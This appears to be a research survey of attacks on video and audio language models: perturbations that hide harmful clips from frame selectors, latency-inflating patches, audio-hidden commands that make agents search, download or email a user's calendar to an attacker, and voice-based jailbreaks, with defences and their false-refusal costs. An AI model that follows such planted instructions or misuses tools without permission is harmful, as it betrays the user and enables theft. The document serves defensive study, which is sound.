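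The perturbation was prepared on public stand-in models, without querying the target. The tests combined three frame-selection methods with six video models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. DKS avoids picking similar frames, AKS spreads some of its choices over the timeline, and FRAG ranks frames by relevance alone. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the percentage of cases in which the model failed to recognise the harmful clip.

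| Selection method | Clip inserted without a perturbation | Clip with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| DKS | 42.2 | 90.5 |
| AKS | 30.2 | 88.8 |
| FRAG | 16.7 | 90.5 |

When a model samples evenly spaced frames, inserting an unaltered harmful clip succeeds about 90% of the time. Selecting frames by relevance greatly reduced that rate, but the perturbation removed most of the improvement. The test favoured the defender because the selector's query described the harmful clip.

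Cao and colleagues argue that the attack works by keeping harmful frames out of the selection, not by making them unrecognisable. Their measurements on AKS support this. AKS kept an average of 1.69 of the four available harmful frames without the attack and 0.71 with it. Evenly spaced sampling, which ignores relevance scores, kept 0.92 with or without the attack.

The explanation does not fit DKS, which scores frames with CLIP. The main attack targets another scorer, BLIP, and barely changed the CLIP score. In the frame-by-frame tests, it removed no harmful frames from DKS's selection, yet the attack success rate with DKS more than doubled. These tests used a smaller reimplementation of the selectors, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But the perturbation may also impair the video model's own processing of the frames, in which case protecting the selector would not be enough.

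Re-encoding, which most platforms do to every upload, weakened the attack. On AKS, its success rate fell from 94% to 83% after one ordinary round of compression and to 46% when the resolution dropped to 360p. Shrinking a frame averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the perturbation. An attacker could probably regain some of the lost success by optimising the perturbation for the re-encoded file, but the study did not test this.

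### Dropping tokens within a frame

The language model's attention compares tokens with one another, so the computation grows with the square of their number. A video can produce many tokens. LongVA, for example, turns 128 frames into more than 18,000 visual tokens (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*). Many systems therefore rank the visual tokens by estimated importance and keep only the top ones.

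A small change to an image can reorder this ranking. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to still images and found that models lost more accuracy when they kept fewer tokens. When the researchers forced the models to keep the tokens they would have chosen for the clean image, accuracy on the noisy image returned almost to normal. Most of the damage therefore came from dropping the wrong tokens rather than from noise in the tokens that remained.

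A developer who tests only the full model may never see failures that appear after compression. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image attack designed to make the compressed model fail while the full model still answers correctly. It did so in 20.4% of cases on average, while the full model failed in 6.9%. On questions about which objects were present, the rate of these compression-only failures rose from 7.6% to 27.0% when one compression method kept 32 tokens instead of 192. The attacker needed the weights of the vision encoder but not those of the language model. Li and colleagues also tested a defence that steadies the choice of tokens across shifted copies of the image, which substantially suppressed the attack until they adapted the attack to it.

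Compression does not always weaken a model, because discarding tokens can also discard the attacker's changes. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) describes a pruning method that outperformed competing methods on both clean and attacked images, including under an attack designed for compressed models. The effect depends on how the software picks tokens, so developers need to test the compressed version at the settings they will deploy. All three studies used mainly still images, so the rates for video could differ.

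### Memory in live streams

A model that processes a live stream has to drop tokens continually because the stream has no end. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *KeyMem* that a busy stretch of footage can take up most of the model's memory. They limited Qwen2.5-VL-7B's memory to eight seconds' worth of visual tokens and played it 80-second streams. When 20 seconds of the stream carried on-screen captions, a common scoring rule gave that segment 84% of the memory, and accuracy on questions about the whole stream fell from 79.4% to 58.3%. Nobody had optimised the captions to cause this, so an ordinary news ticker might do the same.

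Their remedy limits how many tokens any period of the stream can keep. With $B$ tokens of memory, periods of $W$ seconds and a limit of $\lfloor\rho B\rfloor$ tokens per period, a segment lasting $L$ seconds can never hold more than

$$\left(\lceil L/W\rceil+1\right)\lfloor\rho B\rfloor$$

tokens. In the main tests, $B$ was 512, $W$ was 10 seconds and the limit was 96. A 20-second segment can overlap three periods, so it can hold at most 288 tokens, or 56% of the memory. With the limit in place, the captions took 34% and accuracy was 85.0%. The calculation is cheap, taking at most 13.3 milliseconds on one processor core.

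The limit reserves memory for other footage but does not guarantee that the model keeps the useful parts. A simpler rule that divides memory equally over the elapsed stream often kept more early evidence. Neither rule helps when distracting text covers the entire stream. Song and colleagues also simulated an attacker who chose natural footage to cause wrong answers. Accuracy on questions about earlier events fell from 86.7% to 64.4% even when the model kept all the footage, so some of the damage came from confusing footage rather than lost memory.

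### Making a model answer at length

An attacker can also try to waste time and energy by making a model generate unnecessary tokens. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a visible patch that makes video models give long answers when short ones would do. The training discouraged short replies and the token that ends an answer. Computing the patch requires white-box access, but the attacker can then paste it into new videos without further computation.

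These are the averages for BDDX, a collection of driving videos, where most questions called for a brief answer:

| Model | Normal answer (tokens) | Answer with patch (tokens) | Normal delay (s) | Delay with patch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 | 9.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 | 15.57 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 | 11.47 |

The headline 205-fold increase in answer length comes from Video-LLaVA, which normally answered in two tokens. The tests capped every answer at 512 tokens, so delays could be longer on a service with a higher limit. Tang and colleagues report that delay rose more than 15-fold, but the times for Qwen3-VL imply a rise of about 97-fold. The figure of 15 matches the number of seconds added. Other runs with the same model and footage averaged about 173 and 487 tokens, so the effect varied considerably with the setup.

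Earlier attacks of this type worked well on still images. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the Verbose Images attack made answers about eight times as long on average. When Tang and colleagues applied it to video, Qwen3-VL's answers grew only from 2.0 to 2.4 tokens. They explain that video models pool features across frames, which averages out noise that differs between frames. An identical patch in the same place in every frame survives the averaging. Noise computed for one image also fits later frames poorly as the scene changes, and recomputing it for each frame is too slow for a live stream.

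Averaging may not be the whole explanation. In one of the paper's own tests, the answer stayed at two tokens when faint noise replaced the patch. The patch may succeed largely because it overwrites part of the picture instead of changing it slightly, which also makes it easier for a person to notice. Sampling fewer frames did not protect the model. With the patch, it produced 371 tokens when it sampled eight frames, compared with 173 when it sampled 16.

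The researchers simulated a driving assistant that must finish one answer before starting the next. If requests arrive every $\Delta t$ seconds and request $t$ takes $\tau_t$ seconds to process, the total delay $D_t$ is

$$D_t = \tau_t + \max(0,\,D_{t-1}-\Delta t).$$

If a request arrives every two seconds and each takes 15.57 seconds to process, one at a time, the first answer comes 15.57 seconds after its request, the second 29.14 seconds after and the third 42.71 seconds after. The simulation allowed 2.72 seconds for a driver to regain control, so even the first delay could matter. A car that dropped outdated requests would avoid the growing queue but still not get an answer in time.

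The patch transfers best to similar footage. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a patch trained on one driving collection produced 487 tokens on another but only 63 on general questions. The study tested each patch only on the model it was trained for. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, on still images, that does not need the model's weights. The attack used only the length of each reply as feedback and made answers from three commercial services, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38% to 82% longer. Users waited 1.8 to 2.3 times as long.

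For yes-or-no questions, a strict limit on answer length prevents most of the delay. Qwen3-VL takes about 39 milliseconds per extra token, so a 16-token limit would keep the delay under a second, but it would be too short for detailed descriptions. Xing and colleagues tested penalties on repeated words, which shortened attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3 but also changed 94 and 51 of 100 normal answers, respectively. Stopping an answer when it became repetitive shortened attacked answers by only 27% and 36%.

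### What denser sampling and independent screening cost

Sampling a frame at least every four seconds guarantees that any four-second clip appears in at least one frame. For the 160-second video, that means 40 frames instead of 16. Qwen3.5-Omni uses up to about 640 tokens per frame for 720p video. At that maximum, the visual tokens rise from about 10,000 to 26,000, and the attention computation grows about sixfold. One frame per second would take 102,000 tokens and a hundred times the attention computation. An hour of video sampled every four seconds would need 576,000 tokens, more than twice what the model can hold. Even if a sampled frame shows the clip, it may not affect the model's output.

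Sampling at random times stops an attacker from predicting the gaps, but it needs more frames. It takes about 120 random frames to have a 95% chance of catching the four-second clip that 40 evenly spaced frames are certain to catch. An operator can combine the two methods by spacing frames evenly from a random starting point.

A separate image classifier can screen frames with less computation, since it processes each frame independently and the work grows only in proportion to the number of frames. It does not depend on the language model's use of visual features, but it can recognise only the kinds of harm it was built to detect. In their study of omissions, Cao and colleagues suggest screening with a full multimodal model, which would preserve more detail but might require too much computation to run on every upload.

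A harm detector can flag only the frames that the selector passes to it. In the PoisonVID tests, adding a detector to screen the sampled frames lowered the attack success rate by only 8 points, from 93.2%. Combining relevance scores from several models lowered it by 15.7 points, because a perturbation made for one scorer may not fool another. Cao and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the rejected frames. They tried seven defences, but none against an attacker who had prepared for it. Such an attacker could target all the scorers at once.

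Prompt-guided sampling already decodes and scores 60 to 130 candidate frames for a typical video in these tests. Running an independent classifier on all of these frames would require a second pass, but it wouldn't add tokens to the language model's input. For a moderation service, this is probably a better use of computing power than sending every frame to the video model, provided a person reviews what the classifier flags.

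## Commands hidden in recordings and background sound

Suppose an assistant can read a user's calendar and send email, and the user asks it to summarise a recorded meeting. If someone in the meeting hid an instruction in the audio, the assistant might email the calendar to a stranger as well as writing the summary.

Commands hidden in a recording can work because a model that processes both the recording and its user's voice cannot reliably tell which words are instructions to follow. Safety training helps little because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and sending an email is not harmful in itself. The only problem is that the user never asked for it. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked reply can therefore comply with every safety policy.

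A model that only writes text can mislead its user, but the user has a chance to notice. A model that can also search, download files or send email can do damage outside the conversation, and the user may not find out until later.

Users who jailbreak a model can retry as often as they like, while a third party must prepare the attack without knowing what the user will ask. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, similarly distinguishes tampering with audio from attacks that the caller speaks.

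### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, gave the first proof of concept for hiding instructions in images and sounds. They attacked two early open models, LLaVA through images and PandaGPT through images and sound. They used the models' weights to compute changes to these inputs that made the model reply with text of their choosing. When a user asked PandaGPT to describe one altered sound, it produced a phishing message.

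In another audio example, PandaGPT's first reply contained an instruction to mention Italy, and its later replies followed it. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation again each time it answers. If $x_1$ is the user's first question together with the recording, $y_1$ the reply and $x_2$ the next question, the second reply is

$$y_2 = f(x_1 \,\Vert\, y_1 \,\Vert\, x_2),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the pieces end to end. An instruction in $y_1$ is ordinary text by then, and it can affect every answer for as long as it stays in the conversation. The chatbot needs no internet access for this to work, because the user supplies the file.

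The paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues contains a handful of examples and no success rates. They put no limit on the size of their changes to the input, and the user could see the planted instruction in the first reply. They had also tried simply adding a spoken or written command to the input, but this did not work on the models they tested.

### Commands that anyone can hear

Some newer models follow plainly spoken commands in a recording. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) typed a question about a recording and added a different, spoken question to the recording. GPT-4o-audio resisted the spoken question only 3% of the time, Qwen2-Audio 10%, SALMONN 48%, Qwen-omni-turbo 92% and Phi-4-multimodal 94%. A system prompt telling the model to ignore competing instructions raised SALMONN's resistance rate to 75% but GPT-4o-audio's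 only to 5%.

Models that were better at following instructions tended to resist less, though five models are too few to establish a pattern. The added questions were harmless and on the same subject as the typed ones, so a model that answered them might not carry out a hostile command.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in documents, telling the model to use a tool. They then gave it each document either as text or read aloud by a synthetic voice. On GPT-Audio-Mini, attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time as text but only 1.3% when read aloud. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. The models still answered more than 90% of questions about the spoken documents correctly.

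Their explanation is that developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, and use speech mainly as material to transcribe. When they fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions written in images, attacks delivered through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They did not repeat this test with speech, but a voice assistant has to follow spoken requests, and training it to do so would probably make spoken attacks succeed more often too.

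These results are evidence against the idea that a spoken command is inherently more dangerous than a typed one, but they provide little evidence about sound computed to control a model's output. Phi-4-multimodal, which resisted spoken questions best, was among the models that Chen and colleagues hijacked with such sound.

### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues published AudioHijack in April 2026 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attacker knows the model's weights and can alter a recording, but cannot see or change the user's request. The attack faced three obstacles. Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, so the attacker cannot calculate gradients. The user's request, which the attacker does not know, also affects the reply. Finally, the change to the recording must be subtle enough not to make the user suspicious.

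They tested 13 open models with between two and nine billion parameters, and aimed for six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the audio
- refusing a harmless request
- stating false facts
- giving the user a phishing link
- taking on a different persona
- using tools without permission

In 13,000 trials covering the five kinds of misbehaviour that involve no tools, the attack's average success rate was between 84% and 94%, depending on the kind. The user requests in these trials had not been used to prepare the attack.

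Three of the models could use tools. The table shows how often, in percent, each of them carried out the attacker's action when the planted instruction was in ordinary language.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Download a file | 86 | 78 | 89 |
| Read the calendar and email it to the attacker | 95 | 83 | 59 |

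The range of 79% to 96% in the paper's abstract matches the averages over these three models, with calendar theft at the low end and a second version of the web search attack at the high end. Voxtral-Mini lowered the calendar average because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack succeeded less often when the altered passage was a small part of a long recording. On the smallest model, its success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one, although altering a longer passage recovered most of the loss.

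Chen and colleagues relied on acoustic measures and did not test the recordings on listeners, so the tampering may be more noticeable than the word "imperceptible" in the title suggests. The change carried less than a 700th of the energy of the sound, but the researchers measured it against a copy of the original to which they had added a natural echo. A listener might therefore notice the echo, though few people would take it for an attack.

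The attack produced the intended behaviour on SpeechGPT only 15% to 42% of the time, compared with averages above 90% on the other 12 models. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's small vocabulary of audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer ways to steer the output. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require varying vocabulary size within one model, because SpeechGPT also differs from the others in its training.

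### Commercial agents and the vendors' replies

AudioHijack needs white-box access, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not yet generalise well to unrelated models. Published weights let them attack commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral, with these success rates, in percent:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4 | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88 | 97 | 57 |
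| Refuses a harmless request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States false facts | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Changes persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses tools | 58 | 65 | 41 |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers sent 50 attacks that had already worked on their own copy of the model. The rates therefore measure how often these attacks carried over, and a new attack would succeed less often. The attack on Voxtral Small used recordings made for the smaller Voxtral Mini.

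Chen and colleagues reported the flaw to both companies. According to Futurism, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that the company gives developers tools and guidance for adding protection to their applications. Its description of the experiment is fair, because the researchers sent audio through the companies' programming interfaces and defined the models' tools themselves. But Microsoft leaves protection to each developer, and it did not name any measure that would have stopped the attack.

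Chen and colleagues did not test any speaker or phone, although an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), refers to hijacked smart speakers.

### Commands played over live speech

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights. The attacker plays a command near a device while its user is talking to it. They tested ten ways of disguising the command, which fall into three groups: sound people cannot hear, sound they can hear but not recognize as speech, and speech they are unlikely to follow, for example because it is in a foreign language.

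The researchers mixed these commands with recorded user requests and sent the result to 11 models in a simulated environment with tools. The table shows percentages averaged over all the models. The last column shows the effect of a filter they designed.

| Type of command | Attack success rate | User's own request completed | Attack success rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 76 | 23 | 18 |
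| Audible but unintelligible | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| Intelligible but hard to follow | 57 | 24 | 23 |

Across all ten methods, the average attack success rate was 49%. It was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 69%, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27%. Without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%, so Flash-Lite's low attack success rate is not evidence of good security.

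Even a successful attack may be noticed, because the models often fail to do what the user asked. They completed 76% of users' requests on average without interference, but only 25% under attack. A user who asked for the weather and got no forecast would have reason to check what the assistant had done instead.

The figure for inaudible commands also depends on the hardware. A model that takes audio at 16,000 samples a second cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, and ultrasound starts at about 20,000. An ultrasonic command can reach such a model only if a flaw in the microphone shifts it into the audible range. A simulation has to assume that this shift happens, though it varies between real microphones.

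Liu and colleagues therefore also ran physical tests. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate of inaudible commands fell from 69% when the source faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle. These commands also lost strength quickly with distance. Foreign speech carried further, and worked in 10 of 12 cases when tested on three models at distances of two, three, four and five metres. The researchers report only one outcome for each combination of model and distance, so these results can't be used to estimate a success rate.

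They then attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate other apps. While a user asked about the weather and a travel route, a barely perceptible command made the assistant share the phone's live location and text the link to the attacker. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another. The difference matters because the researchers consider inaudible commands best suited to quiet rooms.

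Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, aged 20 to 40, took part in a listening test on the same phone. They did not know when or how an attack would come. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them. Participants often noticed unintelligible sounds. They also noticed the hard-to-follow speech but did not understand its purpose. Producing the inaudible commands took a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. An attacker may not need all this equipment, since Ling, Hu and colleagues report in *Sirens' Whisper* that they used ordinary consumer devices to deliver long inaudible prompts and jailbreak speech-driven models.

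Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only selected devices, rooms and volunteers, and that their simulated tool calls do not prove a real product would carry out the same action. They told the teams behind Doubao and Qwen about the problem, but do not say that either team confirmed or fixed it.

### Detecting an injected command

Liu and colleagues' filter separates overlapping sounds, checks whether the quieter one comes from a different speaker, and transcribes it to see whether it contains meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if all three steps point to an attack. The filter reduced the average attack success rate from 49% to 14%, and in tests on one of the models it worked better than two defences that only changed the prompt.

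The filter wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests when the background noise came from a station, street traffic, a bus or a park, but it blocked 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting where several people were talking. Meetings are also one of the places where distinguishing the user from other speakers matters most. An attacker could defeat the speaker check by replaying or cloning the user's voice, and the filter would probably miss AudioHijack because that attack adds no second voice.

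Chen and colleagues first tried to defend against AudioHijack by adding a warning to the model's prompt, with examples of normal and hijacked replies. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. This check was nearly useless when the attack made the model refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, since such replies look like ordinary failures.

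A detector that compared how much attention the model paid to the recording and to the user's request did much better. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Neither figure says how useful it would be where attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of recordings are malicious, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those while flagging a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

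$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

If the test used equal numbers of malicious and harmless recordings, its results imply that the false alarm rate $f$ was about 1.9%. At that rate, if one recording in every thousand were malicious, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. When the researchers adjusted the attack to avoid this detector, the share of malicious recordings the detector caught fell from 93% to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internal state, so customers of a closed service cannot add it themselves.

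### Limiting what an assistant may do

Software outside the model can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. An assistant that only summarises recordings, for example, does not need an email tool. An attacker can steal a calendar only if the assistant can both read private data and send it out, so an application could remove one of these abilities whenever it processes a recording from an untrusted source. Zhang and colleagues note that such controls can offer stronger guarantees than training or prompts, in some cases provable ones, but take a lot of work to build and integrate.

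Nobody has measured how well such limits work against AudioHijack or commands played over live speech. They would not stop attacks that make the model state false facts, give phishing links or refuse requests, because those attacks need no tools. They also remove functions that people want, such as sending participants a summary after a meeting.

Asking the user to confirm is less restrictive. Voxtral-Mini's result suggests that this helps, but there the model decided to ask, and an attacker who controls the model's output could try to suppress the question. The application would be safer if it asked every time and showed the actual recipient and content instead of the model's description of them. In Krčo and colleagues' test of a speaker-activated backdoor, a clear confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the bank transfer.

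A spoken "yes" is weak confirmation when the attacker can also make sounds in the room, so a tap on the screen is better. People stop reading prompts that appear too often, so it makes sense to keep them for actions such as sending, paying, deleting or sharing a location. Liu and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation whenever their filter raises an alarm, but in a meeting this could interrupt one harmless request in three.

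### Attacks outside research

Attacks on audio language models through hidden or background sound appear to have been documented only in research. The incident monitor's entry on AudioHijack records the researchers' own demonstration. A University of Richmond profile of the computer scientist Doug Szajda likewise describes attacks on commercial systems as mainly proofs of concept, though it concerns older voice assistants.

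Attackers do use text in this way. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month and found instructions aimed at AI systems. Many were pranks or attempts to promote a business. Fewer were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint also found such instructions on live sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

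An attacker who can put text on a web page has little reason to compute an altered recording, which may explain why nobody has reported an attack that uses one. But Google searched only text, and nobody seems to have done a comparable search of podcasts, videos or meeting recordings. A victim might also not notice an attack, since the recording could sound normal.

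## Why spoken requests weaken safety training

A user trying to jailbreak an audio model can choose the voice as well as the words. The model may refuse a dangerous request when the user types it or says it calmly, then answer the same words spoken in panic. The usual explanation is that safety training uses mostly typed examples, so an accent, a strong emotion or a poor signal can make a recording unlike any of them while leaving the words clear enough for the model to answer.

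There is good evidence that refusals depend on the part of the model trained on text. The reason some voices get past those refusals is less certain.

### Refusals depend on the inherited language model

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five audio models built on language models that already had safety training. They averaged each model's internal activations over harmful spoken requests and over harmless ones on similar subjects, and took the difference as a direction. They then removed this direction at one point in the model at a time and measured how far the model still leaned towards refusing. Their score compares possible first words of the reply:

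$$G(x) = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the model's score for starting its reply to request $x$ with word $t$. $R$ lists words that typically open a refusal, and $C$ lists words that typically open a helpful answer, so a higher $G$ means a stronger tendency to refuse.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction from a middle layer of the language model lowered the average $G$ from 6.85 to -0.25. Removing the equivalent direction from the connector's output lowered it by only 0.013. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech. In the other four models, too, the largest effects were in the language model.

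The size of the effect is uncertain because the harmful and harmless requests also differed in phrasing. When the harmless requests were worded more naturally, $G$ fell by 1.79 instead of 7.10. A lower $G$ did not always produce a harmful answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Foo and Lee therefore claim only that refusals depend on these layers, not that the choice to refuse happens in them.

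Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found a similar dependence on words by testing models' responses. Some of their test requests, such as how to use a power drill, are harmless from an adult but not from a child. When a child's voice made these requests, GPT-4o-Audio answered every one directly, and Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account only 39.5% of the time. When the researchers instead added a written note that the speaker was a child, the safest replies from three text models were appropriate 92.5% of the time. Leading audio models could usually identify such cues when asked, so they often failed to act on information they had.

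### The same words in different voices

Plain speech is not always less safe than text. Wang and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed English requests and 92.1% of clearly spoken ones. Jailbreaks spread over several turns sharply reduced refusals in both, especially in text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences that depended on the model, with Phi-4 giving more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text.

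Changing the voice can have a much larger effect. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had a speech synthesiser read 95 harmful requests in six ways without changing the words. Qwen2-Audio answered four of the 95 when they were typed. These are the results for speech:

| Delivery | Harmful requests answered, of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
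| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

The commanding version used a different synthetic speaker, but the other five deliveries alone got answers to 40 requests. In a small test with three human speakers, 25 of 60 recordings in a panicked voice succeeded.

Qian and Li suggest that intense speech may be rare in safety training. In a separate set of recordings, they measured how far Qwen2-Audio's activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The value was +0.42 for neutral speech and -0.31 for panicked speech, which fits their explanation but does not prove it. The model may also treat distress as a call for urgent help, since requests about self-harm succeeded most often, in 10 of 15 cases. But distress cannot be the whole explanation, because the fast voice was not meant to convey it and worked almost as well as the angry one.

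### Three kinds of attack on ten open models

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared a wider range of attacks under the same conditions. They sort jailbreaks into four layers, according to what the attacker changes:

- the semantic layer, meaning the words of the request
- the acoustic layer, meaning the voice, including accent, emotion, age and speaking rate
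- the signal layer, meaning the waveform, through noise, echo or compression
- the embedding layer, meaning the numerical features or audio tokens inside the model

They tested the first three and reviewed other people's work on the fourth. They turned 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, into synthetic speech and gave the recordings to ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the signal layer, they used ordinary audio processing rather than noise computed against a particular model.

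The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, without a defence and with each of two defences. The bottom row gives the benign refusal rate.

| Request | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Conventional text jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless ones | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
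| Best of 20 acoustic variants | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of 20 signal variants | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The 45.8% success rate cannot be compared with the single-attempt figures, because the attack counted as successful if any of 20 variants worked. The variants also differed in language, and only 14% of the recordings were in English. The rate therefore combines the effects of translation and voice, so the results from Qian and Li are better evidence about voice alone.

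The averages hide large differences between models. Without a defence, Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain harmful requests but 45% of those with narrative framing. Voxtral Small answered 86% of the requests with narrative framing, and MOSS-Audio-4B answered only 9%. However, MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56% of benign requests, so some of its apparent safety came from refusing too much.

All of these attacks are quick. Preparing and testing a request took about 12 seconds with narrative framing and 75 seconds with 20 acoustic variants.

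### Stories told aloud

Narrative framing places a harmful request inside a story or role play so that a harmful answer looks like part of the fiction. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesiser to read DeepInception, an existing text jailbreak that uses nested stories, in five styles based on persuasion research. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests.

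| Model | AdvBench, typed | AdvBench, spoken | JailbreakBench, typed | JailbreakBench, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 70.3 |

Each spoken figure is the highest from the five styles, while the typed baseline was not picked from several results, which biases the comparison towards making speech look less safe. Qwen2.5-Omni was still safer with speech, which Yu and colleagues attribute to instability in how it processes audio.

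The 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the paper's abstract comes from a different attack, which revised each request over 30 rounds. The same attack reached 89.6% in an ordinary synthetic voice, so speaking style added less than nine percentage points. On Gemini, at least, most of the danger comes from the wording, which also works when typed.

### What two simple defences cost

The guard model Feng and colleagues tested was VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that screens each recording and blocks any it labels malicious. The defensive prompt is a standing instruction to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally.

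The guard lowered average attack success from 24.5% to 16.5% but raised refusals of benign requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. The defensive prompt lowered attack success to 6.4% but raised these refusals to 46.1%. For each percentage point of attack success removed, refusals of benign requests rose by about 1.7 points with the guard and 1.6 with the prompt.

Everyday users would probably see fewer refusals than this, because the benign requests include sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin. The refusals would mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about such subjects.

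The two defences also had different weaknesses. VoiceShield stopped almost all conventional jailbreaks read aloud but barely affected the acoustic variants, perhaps because most of those were not in English. The defensive prompt worked much better against the variants on average, but it made some attacks more successful on certain models. The success rate of hidden requests rose from 39% to 50% on Voxtral Small, and that of acoustic variants rose from 12% to 22% on MOSS-Audio-4B. A developer therefore needs to test a defence on the model it will protect.

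### Guard models that process sound

SALMONN-Guard screens the recording itself, rather than a transcript, together with the user's typed question. It then either refuses the request or passes it to the main model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 8,500 harmful and 1,800 harmless examples (*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, 2025).

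The tests used three kinds of recording. In the first, harmful speech overlaps with harmless speech. In the second, harmless speech plays over the sounds of violence or sex. The third is a conversation about something dangerous, accompanied by a typed question that refers to it without naming it.

SALMONN-Guard had a clearly lower attack success rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the figures vary. The main results give overall rates of 11.3% for SALMONN-Guard and 66.8% for Gemini, while the abstract gives about 20% for SALMONN-Guard. Weighting the three separate results by the number of recordings gives about 9% and 73%, respectively. SALMONN-Guard also raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings.

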